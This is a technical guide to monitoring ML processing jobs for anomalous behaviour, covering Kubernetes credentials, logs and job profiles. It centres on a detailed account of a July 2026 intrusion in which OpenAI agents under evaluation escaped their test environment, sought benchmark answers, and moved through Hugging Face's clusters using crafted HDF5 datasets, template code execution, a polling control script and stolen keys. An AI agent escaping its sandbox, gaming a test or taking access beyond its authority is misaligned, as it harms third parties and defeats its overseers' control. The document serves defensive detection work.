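# Detecting anomalous behaviour in machine-learning processing jobs

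## What a processing job is and what it is allowed to reach

Machine-learning platforms do much of their work through processing jobs, which are programs that run on shared machines to convert data, train or serve a model, or host an AI agent under test. A queue or a schedule starts the job, which reads its input, calls the services it needs and then stops, usually without anyone having looked at it. Detecting anomalous behaviour in these jobs means using the records they leave to notice when one has done something its task did not require. For example, it may have read a password it did not need, installed an unfamiliar package or connected to an address that no similar job has contacted.

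Security teams have monitored servers for anomalous behaviour for decades. Machine-learning jobs are harder to monitor because many events that would alarm the owner of a web server are routine in these jobs. Deciding whether a job's behaviour is anomalous therefore starts with knowing what the job is allowed to reach.

### One conversion job, from submission to output

Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, shows previews of uploaded datasets in the browser and does the slow work for them ahead of time. Its *Server infrastructure* describes a queue of jobs, workers that carry them out, and a cache that stores the results. One kind of job lists the subsets and splits of a dataset and adds another job to the queue for every split. Another fetches the first 100 rows. The heaviest downloads the whole dataset, converts it to Parquet, a column-based file format, and publishes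 the result. *Overview*, from an older edition of the same documentation, states that this conversion starts automatically for public datasets under 5 GB, so a stranger can start a program on the company's machines just by uploading a dataset.

That documentation covers nothing below the worker. To follow the job further, we assume that the platform runs its workers on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a pool of machines, and rents those machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The converter runs in a container, which bundles a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs. Kubernetes' *Pods* defines a pod as a group of one or more containers with shared storage and network resources. The machine that hosts a pod is called a node, and it commonly hosts many pods at once.

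The pod holds a credential before the converter reads any data. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains that, by default, every pod gets a service account, an identity for the processes inside it, and a service-account token is placed in the pod's file system. The pod uses this token to identify itself to the control plane, the part of Kubernetes that takes requests to create, inspect and delete things in the cluster. According to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, the token lasts an hour by default, and the default account can do little more than read general information about the control plane's interface. But an administrator can grant the account more rights, which then apply to every pod that uses it. A converter has no reason to call the control plane, and AWS recommends switching the token off for such applications.

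The converter does need access to cloud storage, which requires a cloud identity. One source of such an identity is the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that provides temporary credentials as well as information about the machine, such as its location and identifier. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking and block access to instance metadata* notes that every machine of this kind can reach the service by default. The credentials belong to the node role, which is the cloud identity of the machine itself. AWS's *Amazon EKS node IAM role* explains that a node has this role because its Kubernetes agent makes calls to the cloud on the customer's behalf, for instance to attach a network interface or fetch a container image. Converting a dataset requires none of these permissions, but a pod can use the role unless someone has blocked its access to the metadata service.

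The alternative is a workload identity, a cloud identity that belongs to one job instead of the machine it runs on. In the version AWS (2025) documents, an administrator links a cloud role to a service account, and pods that use the account receive credentials for that role. This limits each job to its own permissions only if a separate setting stops pods from reaching the metadata service. Otherwise, the converter has the node role as well as its own, and it may be able to obtain the credentials of other pods on the same node.

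Whether a monitoring team should regard a job's credential request to the metadata service as ordinary depends on the cloud provider and the cluster's settings. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* describes a metadata server on every node that intercepts credential requests from jobs, so such a request is a normal step in getting a workload identity. Microsoft offers a setting that blocks ordinary pods from the metadata service and directs them to workload identity instead. On a cluster with that setting, the same request is unexpected.

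If a dataset needs a library that the container lacks, the converter installs it, preferably from a package mirror, an internal server that jobs use instead of public registries. Installing the library, downloading the dataset and uploading the result all involve egress, which is network traffic from the job to another system. Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster security and upgrades in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* even counts a pod's traffic to the metadata service as egress, and advises customers to block that traffic.

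The job ends by publishing its output. parquet-converter, in *[bot] Conversion to Parquet*, notifies dataset owners that the output is in a separate branch of the dataset's own repository. Some part of the system must therefore have a credential that can write to users' repositories. If the platform ran the job in its own pod, that pod has now finished, and its service-account token stops working 60 seconds after the pod's scheduled deletion time.

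### How the four types of job differ

Conversion jobs are one of four common types on these platforms. The others are training jobs, which adjust a model's parameters using stored data; inference jobs, which serve a finished model to users; and agent-evaluation jobs, which host an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools) while it attempts a test task. The table gives the usual pattern for each type, but platforms vary, so a team needs its own list.

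| Type of job | Where it ordinarily connects | Identities and secrets it ordinarily uses | How long it usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Source of the data, package mirror, output storage | Read access to the input, write access to one output location | Minutes to hours |
| Training | Stored datasets, the other workers in the same run, storage for saved models | Read access to data, write access to saved models | Hours to weeks |
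| Inference | Model store, users' requests, cloud services that the application depends on | A workload identity, sometimes credentials for model registries | As long as the service is up |
| Agent evaluation | The model under test, the task's own target machines, sometimes a package mirror | A key for the model, any credentials that form part of the task | Minutes to hours |

Dataset jobs have the narrowest reach once the input is known, but the input varies a great deal. AMD's *workload helm template to download and preprocess data to bucket storage*, a ready-made configuration for such a job, takes a script rather than a dataset name. The job fetches data, optionally processes it, uploads it and ends. These steps are predictable, but the script can contain any code.

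Kubernetes' *Jobs* gives an example of a training job that starts eight workers together, each with its own graphics processor (GPU). Workers in a run like that typically exchange results throughout, so steady traffic between pods is normal. The same traffic from a conversion job would suggest that something was exploring the cluster.

Inference jobs tend to hold the most valuable credentials. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) identify three groups of credentials that a single compromised inference pod can expose in Kubernetes clusters on Azure, even well-configured ones. The first gives access to internal interfaces and other jobs in the cluster, the second to the systems that build and store software and models, and the third to the cloud provider's management interface. An intruder would normally have to move through several machines to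 collect all of these, but here can get them from one pod.

In an agent evaluation, the model chooses its commands as it goes, so two runs of the same task can start different processes and install different packages, and both can be proper. If the task is a security exercise, proper behaviour may include scanning machines and trying passwords. A list of the places such a job may reach therefore describes it much better than a list of permitted tools. The list would include only specific target machines, a specific model and a specific mirror.

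### Why these jobs are hard to watch

A conversion job opens files written by strangers, so anyone who can upload a file can exploit flaws in the code that reads it. Some datasets also come with their own loading code. Model files carry a similar risk because certain formats can run code as they load. Sharma and Sedai report that almost every production pipeline they have analysed loads model files without scanning them first.

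An intruder's reach depends on the credentials in the pod and also on the pod's neighbours. AWS's documentation on workload identity warns that containers "are not a security boundary", because pods on one node share a kernel, the core of the operating system. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* adds that an unauthorized process on a node may be able to read the service-account tokens of other pods there. The risk is greater on GPU nodes because, according to Sharma and Sedai, they run with the elevated privileges their hardware requires, so an intruder who controls a container frequently controls the node too. A team that lists only each job's intended access will therefore underestimate what an intruder could reach through it.

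On most production servers, a new package appearing in a running container would be a serious warning. Sharma and Sedai report thousands of such installations a day across production machine-learning clusters, as frameworks fetch what they need at start-up and notebooks rebuild their environments. They say that security teams have learned to filter these events out. In the breach they reconstructed, a malicious package was installed in an inference pod like any other package, and identity credentials left the cluster 86 seconds later. Their post is a vendor's account of its own telemetry and gives no sample size, so its frequency estimates are better read as informed impressions than as measured rates. Whatever the exact rate, a team that discards all installation events will miss the harmful ones.

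Processing jobs can end before anyone has time to respond to an alert. The Kubernetes documentation describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities", and its demonstration job lasts 65 seconds. A responder who opens an alert five minutes later may find no process to inspect and no file system to copy, only whatever records the platform had already sent elsewhere. Retries make those records harder to interpret. Kubernetes replaces a failed pod up to six times by default, with growing pauses in between, and the documentation warns that the same program may occasionally start twice even when the job is configured to run once. A burst of repeated connections or repeated reads of the same secret can therefore come from a job that simply keeps crashing.

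A long-lived worker pod takes one job after another from a queue, so its records mix the behaviour of many users' jobs. The records may link an odd connection at 14:05 to the pod, but someone still has to establish which dataset the pod was processing at the time.

### What an odd event can mean

Odd behaviour in a processing job has three main readings:

- **A fault or a new dependency.** The job is doing its assigned work, but a bug, a configuration change or a new library has altered how it does so.
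- **A job taken over from outside.** Someone has used the job's input, its packages or its credentials to make it carry out their instructions.
- **An overreaching agent.** An AI agent inside the job is pursuing its assigned task by means or in places that nobody authorized.

More than one reading can apply to the same event. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) made public a July 2026 intrusion in which, SecurityBrief UK reported, a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker. OpenAI says the intrusion originated in an internal cybersecurity evaluation of its own agents. The event was therefore an outside takeover of a job from Hugging Face's side and a case of agents overreaching from OpenAI's.

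A single record is seldom enough to tell whether a job is legitimate. Sharma and Sedai found that legitimate and attacker-controlled jobs send metadata calls to the same address with the same headers. An alert is a notice that a job deserves a person's attention, and some alerts will therefore be wrong.

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. The base rate is the share of all jobs that are compromised or overreaching, and it limits precision. When nearly every job is legitimate, a rule that rarely flags a legitimate job can still produce mostly false alerts, because there are so many legitimate jobs. False alerts are an old complaint in neighbouring fields. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on cloud isolation, lists them among the drawbacks of detecting escapes from virtual machines while they run.

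A monitoring team can measure precision by investigating its alerts and counting how many were real, but that count does not give the base rate because it leaves out compromised jobs that raised no alert.

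## How dataset jobs led into Hugging Face's clusters in July 2026

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face's clusters began when OpenAI's agents uploaded specially made datasets. The jobs that processed these datasets first disclosed files from the machines they ran on, and later ran the agents' commands. About a day after the first upload, the agents had administrative access to several Kubernetes clusters.

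Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A later technical report from OpenAI gives times in UTC for the main events. The two accounts largely agree on the order of events but differ on some details that matter to a monitoring team.

### Before the first malicious dataset

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were looking for its answers. They reached the internet by misusing the package mirror in OpenAI's test environment. They then took over a publicly accessible code-testing application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. In a passage of its timeline quoted in Willison (2026), Hugging Face called this outside machine a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign".

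On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, then shared the credentials with the other agents. The agents could now upload a malicious dataset under a genuine user's name, so the account's age or reputation would have done little to help Hugging Face detect it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI agents had hijacked two user accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, two months before the July intrusion. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were mapping or testing parts of the network, but saw no sign that they had broken in.

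### How a dataset disclosed a worker's secrets

At 04:35 UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a file format for large scientific data. An HDF5 file can keep its data in a separate file and record only that file's location. This one pointed to a file on whatever machine opened it.

Three minutes later, the agent requested the dataset's first rows, a preview that Hugging Face's workers prepare. A worker opened the dataset, followed the reference and returned the contents of a local file as if they were data. The file listed the worker's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These variables included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. By 05:04 UTC the agents had posted the credentials to a message board they shared.

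The agent had not yet run a command on the worker. Heber (2026), executive director of The HDF Group, which maintains the HDF5 format, describes the uploaded files as valid. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* adds that references to outside files are a documented feature rather than a vulnerability, and that the library reads those files with the permissions of the service using it. That is a fair defence of the library, but a service that opens strangers' files still has to disable the feature or keep secrets where the worker cannot read them.

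This step would have been hard to see in most logs because the worker started no unfamiliar program, contacted no new address, and exposed the secrets through the ordinary preview. A record of the files the worker opened could have shown the problem, as could a check for credentials in the preview before the platform returned it.

### Why the block on remote fetches did not help

Hugging Face restricted what a dataset could make a worker fetch. The news site Forkast reports that its dataset library had an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses, and blocked every fetch from outside the platform. The allowlist was meant to stop a dataset from making a worker call internal services or the metadata service, and it worked. Hatagale says in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents tried a metadata request first and turned to local files after the library rejected it.

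But the allowlist only checked web addresses. When an HDF5 file points to another file on the same machine, the worker reads it from disk, so there is no web address to check. The local file was as useful to the agents as the metadata service would have been, because it also contained credentials.

Another limit of the allowlist was that it applied only to requests made through the dataset library, which it was part of. Later that day, once the agents could run their own code in a worker, they contacted the metadata service directly and obtained credentials for the node role. A network rule that blocked the whole pod from the metadata service would have stopped both attempts, but not the file read.

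### From reading files to running commands

About eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure and the first command on a worker. The agents spent part of that time using what they had already taken. One agent sent requests through a public website-screenshot service, which returned the answers as an image, and recovered a pair of cloud-storage credentials from it. Hugging Face's access logs would probably have shown one of its production credentials being used from the address of an unrelated screenshot company.

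Agents in other test runs repeated the original file read. Another agent used a separate flaw in HDF5 file handling to make a worker return a small piece of its memory.

The first command ran at 16:07 UTC. It came from a template in a dataset's configuration. A template is text with expressions for a program to fill in. The worker evaluated these expressions without limiting what they could do, so one of them started an operating-system command. Unlike the file read, this step could have left a clear trace in process records, because a program that normally converts data had started a command unrelated to that work.

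Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, described the entry differently, naming a dataset loader that ran remote code along with the template flaw. According to Elastic, a security software company, the 27 July timeline clarified that the two paths were a file read followed by code execution through a template. A team that wrote its detection rules from the first disclosure alone would have looked for code running at both steps and missed the file read.

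### From one worker to several clusters

Later on 11 July, an agent installed a small control script on the workers. Every five seconds the script fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran anything new and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Dataset workers read from and write to Hugging Face repositories all day, so a list of permitted destinations would not have exposed this traffic. Its regular timing might have exposed it, as might the workers' repeated use of a dataset that was not part of any job.

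When it started on a worker, the script also uploaded machine details and temporary node-role credentials from the metadata service. According to OpenAI, one agent used these credentials to read information about the node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied the agent's requests for wider listings and for Secrets, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

The agents also obtained credentials that gave them wider access. By 19:32 UTC they had found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories in a Kubernetes Secret, and by 20:18 they had a key for its corporate virtual private network (VPN), which gives machines access to internal systems. Shortly before midnight, an agent used a worker's service-account token to read a Secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. It used that credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations and obtain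 a read-only administrator's view of a cluster.

A dataset worker normally has no reason to read that Secret. The control-plane audit log records such requests, so it could have shown the read and the service account that made it.

Early on 12 July, an agent created a privileged pod in a separate, connected cluster. The pod could access its node's network, processes and file system, which amounts to control of the node. Another agent created a pod in a second connected cluster. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one worker pod to having administrative and node-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

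The accounts disagree about how the agents first gained root access, or full control, on one of Hugging Face's nodes. Forkast and Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* both say they created a privileged pod. OpenAI says an agent requested a token from Kubernetes and used the kubelet, the Kubernetes process that manages pods on a node, to enter a privileged workload that was apparently already running. Both may have happened, on different nodes. If OpenAI's version is right, an alert for new privileged pods would have missed the first node takeover. The control-plane audit log would also have shown only part of the takeover, since it does not record requests sent directly to the kubelet.

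The agents then used the VPN key to connect the outside machine to Hugging Face's internal network. Early on 13 July they downloaded private source code through that connection. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change. The pull request triggered an automated build that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached production. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its checks of container images and published packages found no problems.

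### Which logs could have shown each step

The table lists the logs that would ordinarily record each step. Many platforms do not keep all of these logs by default, and file-access records usually need extra software on the node.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Log that could show it | Control that held or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returned a local file containing credentials | File-access records, the preview itself | The allowlist held for remote addresses; nothing stopped the local read |
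| 11 July, 16:07 | A worker ran a command from a dataset's configuration | Process records | Failed: the worker did not restrict template expressions |
| 11 July, later | Workers fetched commands from a public dataset every five seconds | Egress records, repository access logs | Failed: the traffic went to Hugging Face's own platform |
| 11 July, evening | Workers obtained node-role credentials | Network records for the pod, cloud audit log when someone used the credentials | Failed: pods could reach the metadata service. Held in one case: the credentials could not read Secrets |
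| 11 July, evening | An agent gained root access on a node | Control-plane audit log for the token request, process records from the node | Failed: the boundary between pod and node |
| 11 July, before midnight | A worker's token read the access tool's Secret | Control-plane audit log | Failed: the service account had permission to read it |
| 12 July, early | An agent created a privileged pod in a connected cluster | That cluster's control-plane audit log | Failed: the cluster accepted the pod |
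| 12 July, 22:59 | An outside machine joined the corporate VPN | VPN enrolment log | Failed: a stolen key was enough to join |
| 13 July | An agent changed a private repository and triggered a build | Repository and build logs | Held: the change was not merged |

Admission policies are the usual control against privileged pods. They check a request to create a pod before the cluster accepts it. Forkast reports that no such policy blocked the agents, and Hugging Face says it has since introduced stricter admission controls.

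The controls that worked mostly limited one route while another stayed open. For example, the node role could not read Secrets, but a worker's service account could read the most important one. A log of refused requests would therefore have been useful even where the controls worked, because a worker does not need to ask for Secrets to convert a dataset.

### The scale of the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that only about two and a half of those four and a half days involved activity inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's timeline and the accompanying replay are both titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The replay sorts the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which here are groups of actions, not machines.

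The daily counts appear in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment, setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Movement through Kubernetes and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

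The busiest day, 11 July, averaged one action every 11 seconds. A person reading events one at a time could not have kept up, particularly on a Saturday.

The agents took 4,914 actions in the first two days, before the first malicious dataset reached a Hugging Face worker. Many took place on the outside machine, where Hugging Face had no sensors. It could count them only because investigators later recovered the agents' logs from that machine. Dividing the number of actions Hugging Face noticed by the total of 17,613 therefore does not give the share it detected. Subtracting the 4,914 from the total does not correct this, because the agents kept using the outside machine after 11 July.

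OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 dataset workers, while Forkast mentions eleven nodes. Both figures could be correct, since worker pods share nodes, but they come from different accounts and may not cover the same activity. In *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, Shivam reports that METR, an AI safety research organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board, of which about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

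The sources also differ on timing. noze puts the first command on the outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI's report puts it at 08:30. The gap does not change the order of events inside Hugging Face, and a separate source, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, supports the timing of the most serious phase. It describes 544 objects, including tools, command output and stolen files, that the agents left in two public repositories between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 UTC on 12 July. The uploads began just under an hour after the first command in OpenAI's account and cover the hours in which the agents moved from workers to clusters.

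Hugging Face identified five customer datasets whose contents the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with the test. Dubach warns against treating that number as the full extent of the intrusion. The agents also obtained operational metadata, four private code repositories and credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems.

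## Recording what jobs do and writing down what they should do

The logs that could have shown the July intrusion come from several systems, and a team has to switch many of them on before an incident. The team also needs a description of normal behaviour to compare the logs with. A job profile provides one by listing the destinations, identities, secrets, packages and child processes that a type of job needs.

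### Where the evidence comes from

A kernel-event sensor is a program on each node that records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel to start a process, open a file or connect to an address. A network-flow log is a cloud provider's record of which addresses exchanged traffic, and how much. The delays in the table are approximate and depend on the product and its settings.

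| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Usual delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-event sensor | Process starts, file opens and connections, with the container responsible | Work inside a process that needs no system call; events lost under load | Seconds | Processor time and memory on every node |
| DNS log | Names that a job looked up | Connections made directly to an address | Seconds | Storage |
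| Network-flow log | Addresses, ports and amounts of data | Names, content and some kinds of traffic | One to ten minutes, plus delivery | Charges by volume |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to the control plane and the account behind each | Requests sent directly to a node's kubelet | Seconds to minutes | Storage, some load on the control plane |
| Cloud audit log | Actions taken with cloud credentials | How the job obtained the credentials; often, reads of individual stored files | Minutes | Storage, extra charges for file-level records |
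| Package-mirror log | Packages and versions that jobs requested | Software from anywhere else | Seconds | Little |
| Scheduler's record | Owner, image, task, node, start and end | Everything the job does while it runs | None | Little |

Kernel-event sensors, such as Falco and Tetragon on Kubernetes, give the most detailed record of a job. Douglas (2025), of the security company Sysdig, explains that Falco's libraries collect system calls through a kernel module or eBPF, which runs small programs safely inside the kernel. Zehra, Syed and Faseeha (2025), in *FedMon*, a prototype monitor for several clusters, list Falco among the tools that only record events and Tetragon among those that can also block them. Blocking is attractive when jobs end before anyone can respond, but a mistaken rule then breaks a legitimate job instead of producing a false alert.

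Falco passes events out of the kernel through fixed-size buffers, and it can lose events when they arrive faster than it can process them. Falco's maintainers report that users seldom have trouble below about 1,000 events per second per processor, and that above 3,000 Falco may struggle to keep up. They call these figures rough and treat a loss of 1–2% on a fleet's busiest servers as acceptable. Their sample readings show a 96-processor machine handling about 93,000 events a second without loss. A 1% loss on that machine would be more than 900 events a second, any of which could be an intruder starting a shell. But Falco can raise an alert when it drops events, so the team knows the record has a gap.

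Falco does more work when programs make more system calls, so the load it adds depends on the jobs. A team can reduce the load by recording fewer kinds of call. The maintainers suggest testing with process starts alone, then trying connections and file opens while watching for lost events. But a team that recorded only process starts would have missed the July file read.

Falco can also take in Kubernetes audit logs and cloud logs through plugins, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Data Sources*. This puts the evidence in one place, but when a sensor is losing events, the maintainers suggest running it without plugins, among other steps. On busy nodes, it may be better to combine the logs elsewhere.

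Flow logs put no load on the jobs because AWS collects the data outside the path of the traffic, according to its *Logging IP traffic using VPC Flow Logs*. Each record summarizes ten minutes of traffic by default, according to SigNoz's *VPC Flow Logs*, though a customer can choose one minute and pay for more records. On AWS's newer machines the period is always a minute or less. Records may take further time to become available, and the price depends mostly on the volume of data captured, according to Vantage's *VPC Flow Logs Pricing*.

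A flow log records IP addresses rather than domain names, and one address can serve many unrelated websites, so a team also needs DNS records. AWS's *Flow log limitations* states that flow logs leave out queries to Amazon's own DNS server. If a customer runs its own DNS server, the flow log includes traffic to it but not the names that jobs looked up, which the team has to get from the DNS server itself.

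Some managed Kubernetes services leave the audit log off until the customer enables it. The team chooses how much of each request the log keeps. For requests about Secrets, the log should record who asked for what but not the response, because that would copy the passwords into the log.

A package mirror's log takes little effort to keep and records precisely which packages the mirror supplies. It doesn't record packages that a job downloads from a public registry or finds inside a dataset, so it works best when a network rule makes the mirror the only place jobs can download packages from. The log is also worth checking for misuse of the mirror itself, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet by misusing one.

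### Whether a metadata query leaves a record

AWS's *Unsecured Credentials* explains that CloudTrail, the cloud audit log, records any action someone takes with credentials from the metadata service, along with the identifier of the machine they came from. A field in the same record gives the version of the metadata service that supplied them, according to Tenable's *The next step in the IMDSv1 redemption journey*. CloudTrail does not record the query that fetched the credentials, and neither do network records. Flow logs leave out traffic to the metadata service, and AWS's *Traffic Mirroring limitations* says that mirroring, which copies whole packets for inspection, leaves it out too.

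For each machine, AWS publishes a count of calls to the older version of its Instance Metadata Service, which does not require a session token (AWS, *Transition to using Instance Metadata Service Version 2*). A job that uses the newer version adds nothing to the count. An answer in *imdsv2 upgrade problem*, a thread on AWS's help forum, says that the count also does not identify the program that made a call. To find the program, the team has to record the call on the machine, with a kernel-event sensor or with a packet analyser that AWS provides.

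Microsoft offers a fuller record for virtual machines on Azure. Its Metadata Security Protocol has an audit mode in which an agent on the machine intercepts each metadata request and logs information about the caller. *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Jehudi, 2025) says the agent does this interception with eBPF, and Microsoft says the agent can rely on the kernel to identify the process behind each request. The protocol is off by default and was still in preview when Microsoft wrote its setup guide. The agent writes the log to the machine's local disk, so a team that rebuilds a compromised node, as Hugging Face did, would erase the evidence unless it had first copied the log elsewhere.

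It is less clear which Google Cloud logs record a pod's request for credentials. Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging* covers calls to the interface that creates credentials for service accounts, which is separate from the metadata server on each node. Some of these logs exist only if the customer has enabled them for Google's identity service or for all services. A team on Google Cloud can make a test request from a pod and check which logs contain it.

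Records from the machine can still arrive too late to act on. Elastic's ready-made detection rule *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* uses network events from the host and runs every five minutes. A job that lasts 65 seconds could query the metadata service and end before the rule next runs.

### Joining events to one job

Each source identifies a job differently. A kernel-event sensor records a container, a flow log records an IP address, Kubernetes records a service account, and the cloud provider records a role. The scheduler's record can link these sources if it includes each pod's unique identifier, node, IP address, service account, image, and start and end times. The platform has to save these details while the pod exists, because Kubernetes discards its copy when it deletes the pod.

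Joining by address is unreliable for short jobs because clusters reuse addresses. If a pod ends at 14:05:20 and a new pod gets the same address ten seconds later, a flow record for that minute may not show which pod made a connection. If each record covers ten minutes, nine 65-second jobs could have used the address one after another.

Pods on the same node often share a network interface too. When traffic goes to one of an interface's additional addresses, AWS's flow log records only the interface's main address unless the customer has asked for an extra field. To add that field later, the customer has to delete the flow log and create another, so this is a choice to make before an incident.

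Cloud providers have started to do some of the joining themselves. *Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) Flow Logs introduces additional metadata* (2026) announces that AWS flow logs can now include the tags that customers attach to machines and network interfaces. However, a machine's tag identifies the node rather than the pod, and tags may be missing or wrong during the first hour after someone sets up the log. AWS can also add job details to flow logs for its own container service, but only after it has received both some traffic and a notice that the job is running. A stopped container may still appear in those records while the rest of its job continues.

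Shared credentials make it harder to trace a request to a single job. If someone uses node-role credentials, the team can use CloudTrail to find the node, but that node may host twenty pods. A kernel-event sensor can narrow the search by showing which pods contacted the metadata service beforehand. Several may have done so, and the one responsible may have ended hours earlier. Giving each type of job its own workload identity removes much of this uncertainty, though two jobs of the same type may still share one. Kubernetes requests are easier to trace because modern service-account tokens are tied to a pod, and the audit log can include the pod's name.

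A long-lived worker also needs to log the task's identifier whenever it starts or finishes a task. If it handles several tasks at once, it should run each in a separate child process, so that events can be traced to the right task through their process lineage, the chain of parent processes behind each event. Starting a new pod for every task makes monitoring simpler but is slower, since each pod takes time to start.

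*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it matched the agents' recovered logs with its own platform logs, particularly those from the dataset-processing nodes, the API and the pod. A team cannot count on an intruder to leave such a log, so it should test whether it can trace an event to a job using only its own records.

### Declaring a profile or learning it

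A team can write a job profile from the job's specification, which names the image, the service account and the secrets that Kubernetes will supply. Someone who knows the program adds the destinations and child processes it needs. The profile is ready before the first run, another person can review it, and a past intrusion cannot have influenced it.

A declared profile can leave out normal behaviour because people do not know everything their software does. Microsoft's guide says that customers are often unaware of how much their machines use metadata services, because some of the use comes from software they did not write. Specifications also tend to list what a job may use, which can be much more than it needs. If the service account in the specification can read every Secret in the cluster, copying its permissions into the profile would make the worst events of the July intrusion look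 normal.

The other approach is to learn the profile from past runs. For metadata access, Microsoft recommends turning on audit mode, using the logs to identify legitimate applications, putting those on an allowlist and then blocking everything else. This approach catches dependencies that people forget, and it suits training jobs whose code changes every week. But the observation period has to run from a machine's startup to its shutdown. According to the AWS Security Blog, most applications that use the older metadata service call it when a machine starts or shuts down, so a week of observation in between could miss those calls.

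A learned profile can also be statistical. In *FedMon*, an agent on each node turns system calls and network events into counts and short sequences. One model learns normal activity across clusters, and another looks for outliers within each cluster. Zehra and colleagues tested this on three small clusters running on a single computer and hosting a web server and a database. Those are steady services, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would learn the behaviour of conversion jobs or AI agents.

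The main danger in learning a profile from past runs is that they may already include an intrusion. If Hugging Face had learned a profile in June from the previous six weeks of jobs, it could have recorded as normal the effects of the unusual files that OpenAI agents reportedly sent in May.

Zehra and colleagues tested a related problem by having one cluster submit misleading updates to the shared model. Detection got worse when all updates were simply averaged, but a method that rejects updates inconsistent with the rest preserved accuracy. This method works when most participants are sound, so it would not help a platform whose jobs all use the same compromised package, because the harmful behaviour would be consistent across them.

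For jobs with few needs, such as dataset conversion, it is better to declare the profile and use past runs to find omissions. The team then needs to explain each difference between the two before adding it to the profile. Microsoft's guide similarly advises customers to review flagged requests as possible attacks or incompatibilities before they start blocking. Learning the profile from past runs is more useful for training jobs with varied code. For agent evaluations, a team can declare the permitted targets but has little use for a learned list of commands.

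### A profile for a dataset-conversion worker

The following profile is for a worker that converts one dataset at a time and whose image already contains every library the converter needs.

| Part of the job | What the profile permits | Where a violation would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Input storage | Reading the dataset named in the task | Storage access log |
| Output storage | Writing to the output location for that dataset | Storage access log |
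| Internal services | The task queue, plus DNS lookups | Flow log, DNS log |
| Cloud identity | The worker's own workload identity, obtained by the provider's normal route | Kernel-event sensor, cloud audit log |
| Files and secrets | The image's own files, a temporary directory and the worker's storage credential | Kernel-event sensor |
| Packages | No installations while the job runs | Package-mirror log, kernel-event sensor |
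| Child processes | Further copies of the converter; no shells or download tools | Kernel-event sensor |
| Kubernetes | No requests, and no service-account token in the pod | Kubernetes audit log |

The storage entries name a dataset rather than a whole platform because a list of permitted websites would have allowed the July control script's traffic. To apply the rule, the monitoring system must look up the current task in the scheduler's record. A stronger version would give the worker a credential that can read only that dataset and write only to its output location.

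The identity entry depends on the provider. On AWS, a converter with a workload identity does not need the node role, so the profile can treat any request for node-role credentials as a violation. On Google Cloud, requests to the metadata server are normal, so the profile would permit them and limit which identity the worker can obtain.

The file entry will need the most adjustment. Language runtimes read system files as they start, for example to count processors, and some libraries start a helper program when they load. A few test runs should reveal these files and programs, and the team can then permit each one by name. A general exception for system files would be a mistake because it could also cover the file of environment variables that the agents read in July.

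Banning installations also has a drawback, because some datasets need a library that the image lacks. The platform can reject those datasets or send them to a second type of worker that is allowed to install packages from the mirror. The second worker needs its own profile and should hold fewer credentials.

If the pod has no service-account token, requests from the worker to Kubernetes do not carry the worker's identity. The audit log may then contain only an IP address, which the team has to match to a pod.

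This profile would have marked the July file read, the template command and the reading of Secrets as violations. It could still have missed the HDF5 flaw that made a worker return part of its memory, because that need not have involved an unusual file, process or connection.

### Keeping the profile current

Framework updates gradually make a profile out of date. A new version may contact a different address, start a helper process or read another configuration file, and every job that uses it then triggers the same alert. Automatically relearning the profile from recent runs would quickly stop these alerts, but it would also add the behaviour of any intruder active in those runs to the profile.

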